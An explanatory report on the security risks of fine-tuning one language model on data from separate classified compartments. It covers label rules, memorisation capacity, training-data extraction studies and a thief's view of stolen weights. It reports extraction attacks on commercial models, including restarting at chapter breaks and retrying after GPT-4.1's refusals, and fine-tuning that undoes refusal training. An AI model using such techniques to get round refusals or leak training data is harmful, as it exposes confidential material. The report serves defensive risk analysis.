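# Training one AI model on data from separate compartments: theft risk, lost access controls and protection of the weights

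## How restricted data is kept apart and what training does to the boundaries

Governments, companies and hospitals keep their confidential data in separate stores and decide who may read each one. A large language model, a program that produces text after training on a large body of documents (its corpus), works best when the data is combined. Whatever it retains from the corpus is held in one set of numbers, its weights. An organisation that trains a single model on many of its stores gets an assistant that can connect facts no single employee sees together. It also gets one file that holds some of the content of every store, with no permissions inside the file to control who can read which parts.

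The US government already faces this choice. Trump (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days from 5 June to start exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" (networks walled off from others). Earlier in the year, a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data drew immediate criticism, according to German (2026) in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the difficulty to German as a catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but a model fed too little cannot do its job.

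### Levels, compartments and access lists

The US rules for national security secrets are public, so they are a convenient model for the rest. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), or Executive Order 13526, sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order is still in force. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, cited it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* on 17 August 2026. ISOO's notices up to 4 November include no replacement.

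A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. Under section 4.1 of the order, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require this specific information for an authorised government task. Someone whose clearance is high enough may therefore still be barred from reading a file. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq, who should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.

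A compartment is a set of restricted data within a classification level, open only to people its managers have approved for that set, whatever their general clearance. Obama's order provides for one form of compartment, the special access program. Normally only six senior officials or their deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual access criteria for its level do not protect it well enough. The number of people with ordinary access must stay "reasonably small", and agency heads review each program every year.

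Computer systems usually restrict data with an access control list, a record on each file or folder of who may read it. When someone tries to open a file, the system checks the list and refuses anyone who is not on it. Companies depend on these lists. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe how services such as SharePoint and Google Workspace give each document its own list, on which an entry may be one employee or a whole group. For example, the human resources department can read the pay policies but an engineer cannot. Hospitals more often restrict access by patient. The record system opens a patient's chart to the staff treating that patient, may put psychiatric notes behind a further restriction, and often lets a doctor override the limits in an emergency, on condition that a privacy officer reviews the access afterwards.

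Separating data this way limits how much one failure can expose. A disloyal employee can copy only the files they are allowed to open. An intruder with a stolen password gets only its owner's permissions and has to break in again to reach other compartments. If a million reports are split equally among ten compartments, a person approved for one compartment can take 100,000. The protection is weaker where system administrators can open everything, and accounts with very wide access contributed a good deal to the mass leaks of the past two decades.

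Keeping data in separate compartments also lets the system log who opens each document and when. If a document reaches someone who shouldn't have it, investigators can start with the people who opened it. The system can also raise an alarm when someone opens, for example, four thousand documents in one night.

Separating data into compartments can hide useful connections, because a fact in one compartment may explain a puzzle in another and nobody sees both. Obama's order limits access, but it also requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify. A model trained on data from several compartments might find some of the connections that people miss.

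### Labels that follow the information

US classification rules cover new documents written from classified sources, a case that access controls on data stores don't address. Under section 2.1 of Obama's order, anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document must carry forward the sources' markings and list the sources if there are several. The originating agency also marks which portions of a document are classified and at what level, so a reader can tell a Secret paragraph from an unclassified one. Nearly all classification is derivative in this way. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reports 58,501 original decisions to classify information and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which figures are available.

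Computer scientists began to turn such rules into mathematics in the early 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a technical report for the research corporation MITRE, set out a general model of a computer system with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". The Bell-LaPadula model that grew out of this work has three rules:

- A program may read a file only if the clearance of the user it acts for is at least as high as the file's label ("no read up").
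- A program that reads one file may not write what it does into another file with a lower label ("no write down").
- An ordinary access list must permit the action as well.

The ban on writing data down to a lower classification level guards against untrustworthy software run by a trustworthy user. Without it, if someone with a Top Secret clearance ran a text editor containing malicious code, the editor could copy everything it reads into a file that anyone can open.

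Compartments complicate the phrase "at least as high". A label becomes a pair: a level L and a set of compartments C. One label dominates another if its level is equal or higher and its set includes every compartment in the other's set:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

A person approved for Top Secret and compartment A may not read a Secret file in compartment B, even though the file's level is lower, because B is missing from the set. Anything made from both kinds of material needs the lowest label that dominates both. That label has the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of either:

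(L₁, C₁) ⊕ (L₂, C₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

A summary that draws on Top Secret material from A and Secret material from B is therefore Top Secret, with both compartments on its label, and only people approved for both may read it. Under this rule, combining material can only raise a label. A report that uses one harmless date from compartment B takes on all of B's restrictions until someone with the authority reviews it and lowers the label by hand.

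### When the whole is more sensitive than its parts

The combining rule works only if a product is never at a higher level than its most sensitive ingredient. This fails in cases of aggregation, where separate items reveal more together than any of them does alone. In a standard example, the location of one missile silo might be unclassified while a list of all 500 is secret.

In the US, Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's order on classification lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. The previous order, number 13292, had the same wording. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had directed Navy classifiers to pay more attention to such cases.

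Specialists have disagreed about whether it makes sense to classify a compilation of unclassified items. Quist, in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first printed as an article in 1992, argued that a mere compilation should stay unclassified, because an adversary can collect the same open items and classifying the list protects nothing. If the list does reveal a secret, the mistake was leaving every item in it unclassified. Quist also thought the rule impossible to apply consistently, and repeated an older question about how to classify a list of 23 of the silo locations, or 498, or 499.

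The courts have mostly been more receptive to the idea that a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. In 1978 a federal appeals court said that foreign intelligence work is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger affairs. In a 1982 case, a newspaper reporter had requested the readiness ratings of the US Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described the rating of any single unit as unclassified, but the appeals court let the Army withhold the full set, partly because it accepted that the combination was more sensitive than its elements. Quist read the case narrowly, as the judges deferring to the Army's account of its own regulation. The present order has since settled the rule.

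Quist's best argument, that the adversary can gather the pieces anyway, is weak when access to the pieces is itself restricted. An outsider who wanted to combine the contents of ten compartments would have to get into all ten, and combining them in advance spares a thief that work. Yet section 1.7(e) does not cover this case, because the order defines a compilation as an aggregation of unclassified items. When the items are already classified, the accepted practice is to give the collection the highest level found in it, as in the formula above.

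Quist considered a stricter rule for classified collections. If releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, one Secret item 100 and one Top Secret item 10,000, then 100 different Confidential items should together be classified Secret, and 100 different Secret items Top Secret. An archive of 100,000 Secret reports would reach 1,000 times the Top Secret threshold, if each report adds separate damage. Quist found the rule sound in theory but probably unworkable. A person with a lower clearance might properly read one report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50, and would then hold Secret knowledge without permission, which no security office could police. This accumulation is easier to ignore when the items are spread across many people's memories than when they sit in one file.

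### One model, ten compartments

Suppose an agency takes a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Anyone can download the original weights. The agency fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific corpus. This corpus contains one million reports of 5,000 characters each, with 100,000 reports from each of ten compartments. Together the reports contain 5 billion characters, or about 5 gigabytes of plain text. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not the file size.

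Training starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An English token averages roughly four characters, so a report comes to about 1,250 tokens and the corpus to 1.25 billion. A report's access control list is stored in the file system, separately from the text, so it is not included in the tokens. A marking typed at the top of the page is converted into a few tokens along with the rest of the text.

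Software then shuffles the reports and feeds them to the model in batches. With 800 reports to a batch, about 80 come from each compartment on average, and one pass through the corpus takes 1,250 batches. At every position in every report the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The error at that position depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that really followed:

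error = −log p

If a report reads "the source met his handler in Vienna" and the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.01, the error at that word is 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.7. Training lowers the error, and it can do so by making the model retain the fact about Vienna or by making it better at writing such reports in general. Researchers have to measure how much each contributes.

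The adjustment comes next. For each parameter the software calculates how a small change in it would alter the error on each report, averages the results over the batch and moves the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the step is

new value = old value − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈₀₀) / 800

where gᵢ is the slope of report i's error with respect to that parameter, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

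The addition inside the brackets removes the separation between compartments. For example, a batch might contain only three reports, from compartments A, D and H, and a parameter might start at 0.500000. The report from A would increase the parameter by 4 millionths, the one from D would decrease it by 1 millionth, and the one from H would increase it by 3 millionths. The average is an increase of 2 millionths, so the parameter becomes 0.500002. No one can tell from that number which three reports produced it, because countless other combinations would have given the same result. The next batch then changes the parameter again.

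Recording every training step would not let the agency recover the boundaries either. The slopes for a report depend on the values of all the parameters when the model trains on it, and earlier reports from other compartments have already shifted those values, so compartment H's contribution depends partly on what A contributed before it. Subtracting the open base weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the total change from all ten compartments, but not how much each one contributed.

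### What the permissions can still govern

The agency can put an access control list on the whole 140-gigabyte file, but not on compartment H's share of it, because no separate part of the file holds what the model learned from that compartment. The agency also cannot close off a region of the model when somebody asks a question, because in an ordinary dense model every layer of weights is used to produce every token of the answer, whoever is asking and whatever the subject.

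Bhatt and colleagues say this flattens a company's internal data silos. In their example, a firm fine-tunes a model on files that include pay policies, then gives the model to Bob, who does not work in human resources. Bob may learn the policies from the model, either deliberately or by accident during ordinary work. A paraphrase discloses a policy as well as a word-for-word copy would. Commercial filters that scan outgoing text can catch a card number or a patient identifier by its pattern, but they cannot detect whether a sentence derives from documents that Bob is not allowed to see.

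Markings in the training text do not help much either. A model trained on a million reports with headings will have learned to write headings, and it may put a plausible one above an answer. But it predicts that heading from what usually appears above similar text, so the heading may be wrong, and it does not restrict who can read the answer.

The agency can and should record each question to the model and each answer, with the user's name and the time. But while it can tell from a file server's log who opened a particular report, it cannot tell from the model's log which reports an answer drew on. Obama's order requires a list of sources for any document derived from several classified ones. For any answer from this model, the only exact list is all one million reports it was trained on.

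Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the training run reads from ten compartments and writes one file, so the file's label must include all ten, at the highest level among them. Every answer computed from that file inherits the same label, even an answer about how to format a memo. The model could be allowed to write to lower labels if it were treated as a trusted program, which requires someone to have established that it lets nothing restricted through. That is difficult to establish for a text editor and much harder for a system whose purpose is to restate what it has read.

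US officials have so far relied on the existing rules. A notice of 30 March on the use of AI with classified information (ISOO, 2026) held agencies to all of the order's access and safeguarding requirements when such information is on an AI system, but it contains no specific rule on training. Raymond told German that when every analyst's assistant holds all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond now runs a company that sells an alternative, but the warning is correct if every analyst may use the model. A strict reading of the existing rules would instead limit the ten-compartment model to people already approved by all ten compartments, who could have asked for the reports themselves.

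## Estimating how much of the data ends up in the weights

The ten-compartment model's weights almost certainly hold much less than the full reports, though labelling the model with all ten compartments treats them as if they held every report in full. The amount matters to the agency, which might tolerate a file that contains the gist of its archive but not one that contains the names of its sources. To estimate it, researchers have measured how many bits of information about the training data a set of weights can store, and have given trained models part of a training document to see whether they produce the rest.

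### Memorisation and general learning

A model can complete a training document correctly without having memorised it. For example, it may give the right 31-digit number for 2 to the power of 100 because that line was in its training data, or because it can multiply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and separates the two explanations with a method from data compression.

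Any language model can help to compress text. If it gives a passage the probability p, standard software can store the passage in about −log₂ p bits, so a passage that the model predicts well takes up little space. This is the same error that training lowers, counted in bits. Morris and colleagues compare the model under study with a reference model, which has learned from a far larger body of the same kind of text and so stands for general knowledge of the language. The memorised part is whatever the studied model saves beyond that:

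memorised bits = log₂ (the higher of p_studied and p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

In the report that reads "the source met his handler in Vienna", the reference model might give "Vienna" a probability of 1/64, so that the word needs 6 bits to encode, while the agency's model gives it 1/2, so that it needs 1 bit. The agency's weights then hold 5 bits about that word in that report. If the reference model had also given the word a probability of 1/2, the memorised amount would be zero, even though the agency's model would still produce "Vienna" half the time.

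### How much random data a model can hold

To measure the most a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Because 2,048 is 2¹¹, one token carries 11 bits and one sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so any improvement in prediction has to come from memorisation.

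The researchers trained GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, each for a million steps, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 of the random sequences. Across the range of models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 doubled the file size but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

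With deduplicated real web text, the models again memorised up to the limit. Beyond it, they memorised less of each item as the amount of text grew. If the total memorised stays fixed, doubling the number of sequences halves the amount memorised from each. The total also eventually fell, as the models replaced details of particular items with patterns that held for many. On the largest datasets, the models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages outside it.

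Some passages are exceptions to these averages. When a model with 20 million parameters trained on more English text than it could hold, it memorised most about the passages with the rarest words. Of the twenty passages it memorised best, seventeen contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and it could reproduce one whole Japanese passage from a single token. Intelligence reports are full of code names, transliterated surnames and map references, which are rare in ordinary English. If the pattern carries over to larger models, the agency's model will still hold these identifying details after it has lost the routine prose.

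Weights can also reveal which documents were in the corpus, even when nobody can extract the text. In membership inference, someone who already has a document measures the model's error on it, and an unusually low error suggests that the model trained on it. In one of Morris and colleagues' settings, the test scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, although prompting recovered no passages. They checked their formula for predicting these scores on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, far larger than the ones they filled with random data. On the largest model, trained on 18.9 million sequences, the test scored 0.96. The agency's corpus would make about 19.5 million sequences of 64 tokens, and its model is 45 times larger than that one. A similar test would probably work on the agency's reports too, once the model had trained on the corpus enough times.

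### A lower figure from smaller models

Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-data method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and found 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Their models had only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters. Each training example paired four random tokens with a random label, and the model had to learn the pairings. There were 115 possible labels, so each label carried 6.8 bits of information.

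Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Morris and colleagues counted the information in every token of a sequence. Song and Ye counted only the label, although the model also had to tell thousands of random inputs apart to attach the right label to each. They also trained with dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the signals in part of the network at each step, and with strong weight decay, which continually pulls every parameter towards zero. Both make it harder for a model to retain arbitrary details. Song and Ye also trained for at most 95,000 steps, while Morris and colleagues trained for a million. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them does not show which difference matters most.

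Each figure is the most that one training procedure stored, and a better procedure might store more in the same number of parameters. For an organisation worried about leaks, the higher figure is the safer one to plan with.

### The ten-compartment model under the ceiling

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the agency's 70-billion-parameter model could hold up to 252 gigabits, or 31.5 gigabytes, a little under a quarter of the 140-gigabyte file. A good language model can compress ordinary English to roughly one bit per character, so the 5 billion characters of reports in the archive contain about 5 gigabits of information, or 0.6 gigabytes. The model's capacity is about fifty times that amount. Song and Ye's figure gives a lower capacity of 55 gigabits, which is still eleven times the information in the reports.

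So the agency can't argue that its archive is too big for the weights to have stored, but the calculation doesn't show that they did store it. The base model has already been trained, and its earlier training data competes for the same capacity. Morris and colleagues cite an open model that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that text holds 60,000 gigabits, about 240 times what 70 billion parameters could store. Fine-tuning can displace part of what the weights held before, but the random-data experiments all started from untrained models, so they can't show how much new text a full model can store.

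The ceiling is also a long extrapolation. The largest model that Morris and colleagues filled with random data had 20 million parameters, and the agency's model has 3,500 times as many. The relationship was smooth over the range they tested, which is some reason to trust it at larger sizes, but the second digit of the estimate is unreliable.

The amount memorised also depends on training time, because a model reaches its capacity only after seeing the data many times. In one of the random-data runs, after a million steps, or about 256 passes through a dataset of 8 million sequences, the model had memorised only about 55% of what it stored from smaller datasets. One pass through the agency's corpus takes 1,250 steps and would probably leave far less of each report in the weights than the capacity allows, though each further pass would add more.

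The ceiling is more informative when the corpus is large relative to the model. With one billion parameters the ceiling would be 3.6 gigabits, so at least 28% of the information in the reports could not be in the weights. With 100 million parameters, at least 93% could not be. The agency still would not know which reports the weights contained, and if they held 1% of the reports in full, that would be 10,000 reports.

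### Getting the text back out

Extraction experiments test what a particular model has kept from its training data. Researchers usually give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, about two lines of print. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They had the 825-gigabyte training set, so they could check every answer.

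Larger models reproduced more of the test passages, with a tenfold increase in parameters raising the share by 19 percentage points. Models also reproduced passages more often when they occurred more often in the training data, across a range from 2 to about 900 occurrences, though they reproduced some that occurred only a few times. Longer prompts increased the share too, and the largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. The sample deliberately favoured text with many duplicates, so these percentages show the trends rather than the rate for a typical passage. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the model memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

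The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the passages, all of which it had trained on. A model of similar size that had trained on different web text completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, which suggests that the larger models weren't just better at guessing.

An average over a whole training set says little about any one document in it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore tested 200 individual books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each stop they took 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly:

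p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This product shrinks quickly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it produces the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least one in a thousand, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and well-known quotations passed, so passing the threshold is a good sign of memorisation.

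Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The exceptions were extreme, especially in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with the same number of parameters as the agency's. It reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books used in the test, yet extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book by giving the model the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then feeding its own output back to it, with some help at the chapter breaks. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel in the same collection, was extractable at any of the thresholds they reported.

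An extraction attempt can also fail because the prompt is too short. Extractable passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Someone who already has several pages of a document may therefore be able to extract much more of the rest than someone who has one sentence.

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse such requests and filter what it produces. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words in the right order. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these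 figures can't be used to rank them. The runs covered a dozen books, and most recovered 10% or less.

GPT-4.1's figure was low partly because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they got more of the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that memorised passages remain in a model after safety training that teaches it to refuse. After further fine-tuning, the model can reproduce those passages from a description of a scene, without being given any of the book's own text. An agency that tests its model by asking for secrets therefore learns very little about what the weights contain if the model refuses.

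### Repetition inside an archive

Models probably memorize famous books like Harry Potter so well partly because the internet quotes them so often. A secret report is more like the less-quoted *Sandman Slim*. If it appears only once among a million others, in a single pass of training, the model is unlikely to reproduce it word for word.

But archives contain more duplicates than their owners may realise. An important cable goes to several offices, each of which files a copy, and later assessments quote from it. If four compartments hold the same cable and the agency makes five passes through the corpus, the model trains on that cable twenty times. Repeated passes probably have much the same effect as duplicates, since both adjust the weights on the same text again. The reports most exposed to extraction are then the most widely copied ones, which in an intelligence agency are often the most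 valuable.

Compartments also make duplicates hard to find, because someone has to compare the files across all ten before training. Few people are allowed to do that under the ordinary access rules.

### Exact copies, paraphrases and inventions

Counting only exact matches underestimates what a model remembers. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model's single most likely continuation matched the original exactly for 0.61% of the passages. Counting every passage with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of an exact match raised the share to 1.42%. Also allowing up to five changed, added or missing tokens out of 50 raised it to 2.57%, so the first test missed about three-quarters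 of what the last one found. The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text newer than the model.

The undercount grows with model size. In tests on *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages passed only the looser test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 1,606 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Most of those 1,606 had zero probability of being copied exactly, sometimes only because the spacing around a dash differed. Finding no exact matches in a large model's output is therefore weak evidence of safety.

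The looser test allows five changed tokens in fifty, which hardly matters for a novel, but in an intelligence report those five tokens may contain the whole secret. If a report says that a source met his handler in Vienna, "the source met his handler in Geneva" would count as a match even though the city is wrong, while "the agent saw his case officer in the Austrian capital" would not, even though it reveals the meeting. Detecting a paraphrase requires asking the model factual questions and comparing its answers with those of a similar model that never trained on the report.

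Models also produce text that looks like recall but isn't. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, they recovered no passage long enough to count. Mostly in its own words, the model wrote a scene with the right character, a pale shape among the trees and a tall, gaunt figure stepping out of the dark. The researchers saw similar text from all four models, mixing real plot elements and names with new sentences, though they examined only a few samples closely.

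Such an answer is partly true. Someone who has read the novel can pick out the true parts, but an outsider, or a user of the agency's model who isn't cleared for the underlying report, cannot. Passages that a model rarely reproduces present the same difficulty. If the extraction probability is one in a thousand, a person would need about a thousand attempts on average to get the correct text once, and Cooper and colleagues point out in their study of books that nothing would show which attempt was correct.

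### Facts that no document states

Training can cause aggregation by teaching the model a fact that many documents together imply but none states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on statements of the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function that linked them. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

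Training favours this kind of inference because learning one hidden fact can reduce the error on many documents. Storing a distance of up to 20,000 kilometres, to the nearest kilometre, takes about 14 bits, so storing 300 separate distances takes about 4,300 bits. Identifying one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If the weights already encode where cities are, the model can predict all 300 distances from the city's identity, and the updates from all 300 documents move the weights towards encoding it.

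The effect may be stronger once the model reaches its storage capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model begins to generalize when it can no longer store items one by one and has to share information between them. On that theory, a larger corpus makes each report harder to recover but makes the model more likely to learn what the reports have in common. If they have the location of a base in common, the agency has lowered the risk of leaking individual reports but raised the risk of leaking that location.

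A model with spare capacity can also learn the rule its examples share. Song and Ye's main experiments used division in a form of clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a chosen prime. With the prime 113, there are 12,656 possible problems. The researchers trained models on half of these and tested them on the rest. The training examples didn't include the rule, yet many of the models learned to answer at least 99% of the unseen problems correctly. Some of the smaller models did so without first memorising the examples, even though they had the capacity to. Larger models tended to memorise first and find the rule later. These are toy models doing arithmetic, but they show that a model with ample capacity won't necessarily just memorise its data, and that a model that has memorised its data may still go on to infer something from it.

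Compartments often divide a secret into two linked facts. For example, one compartment may hold the real name behind a code name, and another that person's address. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts in separate documents to test this structure. The models could combine two such facts if they wrote out their reasoning. They failed when they had to answer immediately, although they could succeed if they had known one of the facts before fine-tuning. This failure gives the agency little protection, because current models routinely reason in writing before they answer, and any user can ask them to.

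Suppose five compartments each hold reports of the flying time from the same unnamed airstrip to a different town. One flying time places the airstrip somewhere on a circle around the town. Two usually leave two possible points, and a third rules one of them out. Nobody with access to a single compartment can find the airstrip, but a model trained on all five might learn where it is, given enough reports. An extraction test would miss this because no passage in the data states the location. If the agency removed one compartment from the corpus, the other four would still give the location.

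## Judging what a thief would gain from the model

A thief who wanted the airstrip's location, or anything else in the agency's archive, could look in several places. The ten original stores hold the reports. To train the model, the agency has to assemble all one million reports where the training servers can read them, and that copy is also a target. Any index that lets staff search the whole archive is another. The model matters most as a target if a thief would choose it over the others, or could reach the model but not the others.

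### Size and the number of barriers

For the example agency, the targets compare as follows:

| Target | Size | What a thief gets | Break-ins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One original store | 0.5 GB | 100,000 exact reports | 1 |
| All ten stores | 5 GB | 1 million exact reports | 10 |
| Assembled training set | 5 GB | 1 million exact reports | 1 |
| Search index over everything | about 15 GB | 1 million exact reports, ready to search | 1 |
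| Trained model | 140 GB | an unknown share of the reports, often inexact | 1 |

The figure for the index includes 5 GB for the text and 10 GB for numerical descriptions of its passages, which the search software compares with each question. The 10 GB is based on an assumed five passages per report and 1,024 two-byte numbers per passage.

The model's weights take up 28 times as much space as the text of the agency's reports, so the common picture of a model as a compressed copy of its training data is wrong here. A thief who wanted the reports in a compact form would do better to steal the text itself.

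If the agency trained a model of the same size on a petabyte of satellite photographs, the weights would be about 7,000 times smaller than the photographs. Copying the photographs over a one-gigabit connection would take three months, while copying the weights would take less than twenty minutes. But the weights would lack most of the photographs' detail. If the petabyte held 100 million photographs of 10 megabytes each, and the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter found in experiments on text also applied to images, the model could store about 315 bytes per photograph, enough for a few lines of description but not for the image itself.

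Pooling the reports does reduce the number of barriers. Suppose a spy has a one-in-five chance of getting into any one compartment, and getting into one doesn't help with the next. The chance of getting into all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a single server holds everything and has the same protection as one compartment, the chance of getting everything is one in five. The spy would get 200,000 reports on average from either ten attempts on the separate stores or one attempt on the pooled copy. But the spy has to risk detection ten times to attack the separate stores, and will almost never get the whole archive.

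A model retains only part of its training data, so stealing it brings in less than stealing the pooled reports. Let r be the share of the archive that a thief could usefully recover from the weights. If there are n stores of equal size, and an attempt succeeds with probability p_store against one store and p_model against the model, the model offers the larger average haul when

r × p_model > p_store / n

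If a model is trained on ten stores of equal size, and a thief is as likely to succeed in stealing the model as in stealing any one store, the model is the better target only when r, the share of the training reports that can be extracted from it, is above 10%. If r is 1%, the model would yield only a tenth as many reports as a single store.

The formula treats all reports as equally valuable, but a spy usually wants particular secrets, and the agency probably keeps those in its best-protected compartment. If the model's server is easier to break into than that compartment, stealing the weights offers a way around the stronger protection, even if the managers of compartment H have spent years limiting who can read its files.

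### How earlier leakers got so much

In practice, a thief seeking data from ten compartments may face far fewer than ten barriers. The three best-known American leakers of recent decades were all insiders with very wide access.

Chelsea Manning was an army intelligence analyst in Iraq with unlimited access to two databases of military reports, which thousands of Defense Department staff and contractors used. *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013), written for her court martial, describes how she exported a month of reports at a time while doing other work. She used free compression software to fit all the incident reports from both databases onto one rewritable CD, and kept the labelled disc in the open as a backup. On 8 January 2010 she carried it out of the secure room in her pocket, and on 3 February she sent the files to WikiLeaks. The example agency's whole archive,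 compressed in the same way, would fit on two or three discs. The weights would need about 200, though a modern memory card can hold several copies of them.

Manning also took diplomatic cables. The State Department had begun sharing these over the military's secret network after the September 11 attacks to supply information "for the war fighter", an official testified, according to Courthouse News. A witness confirmed in the *Transcript* of a June 2012 hearing that the shared database held cables with a tag permitting distribution outside the department. Cables without the tag were not in the database, so the labels still limited what Manning could copy.

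Intelligence agencies estimate that Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks. *Congressional Snowden Report* (Atkinson, 2016) reproduces the declassified text of a House Intelligence Committee review. According to the committee, Snowden started with two ordinary download tools that administrators used on slow connections, and wrote short scripts to fetch numbered pages in order. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' network drives, and asked several colleagues for their login details to reach material he couldn't open. His job involved moving large amounts of data between servers, so the volume he copied didn't set off any alerts.

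Hardware was one obstacle that did slow Snowden down. When he changed jobs in 2013, his new desk lacked the type of workstation he had used to copy files out, so he had to drive twenty minutes back to his old building after hours. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputed the committee's account and noted that much of the explanation of his methods is still secret.

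Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence wing and could use one of the two networks that Snowden had copied from. He posted rewritten text and photographs of documents on Discord, a chat service. His leak was far smaller than the other two. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force's inspector general found people in the unit had confused having access to a system with having a need to know what was on it. Some members had also deliberately failed to report security concerns, according to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023).

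None of the three needed a trained model to take secrets from many sources at once, because the government had already joined the stores or given technical staff access across them. An agency with similar systems can't assume that it had ten working barriers before it trained the model. But if its compartments really are separate, training removes more protection than it would have at the NSA in 2012.

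### What stolen weights offer

Extraction experiments don't recover most training passages, so German's warning that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training is partly exaggerated. Raymond, the former CIA analyst, gives a better example of what would attract a spy, imagining an analyst who asks for the real names of all the agency's sources in one part of Asia. In separate stores, those names might be scattered over hundreds of reports in several compartments, but a thief with the model can ask for them in one sentence.

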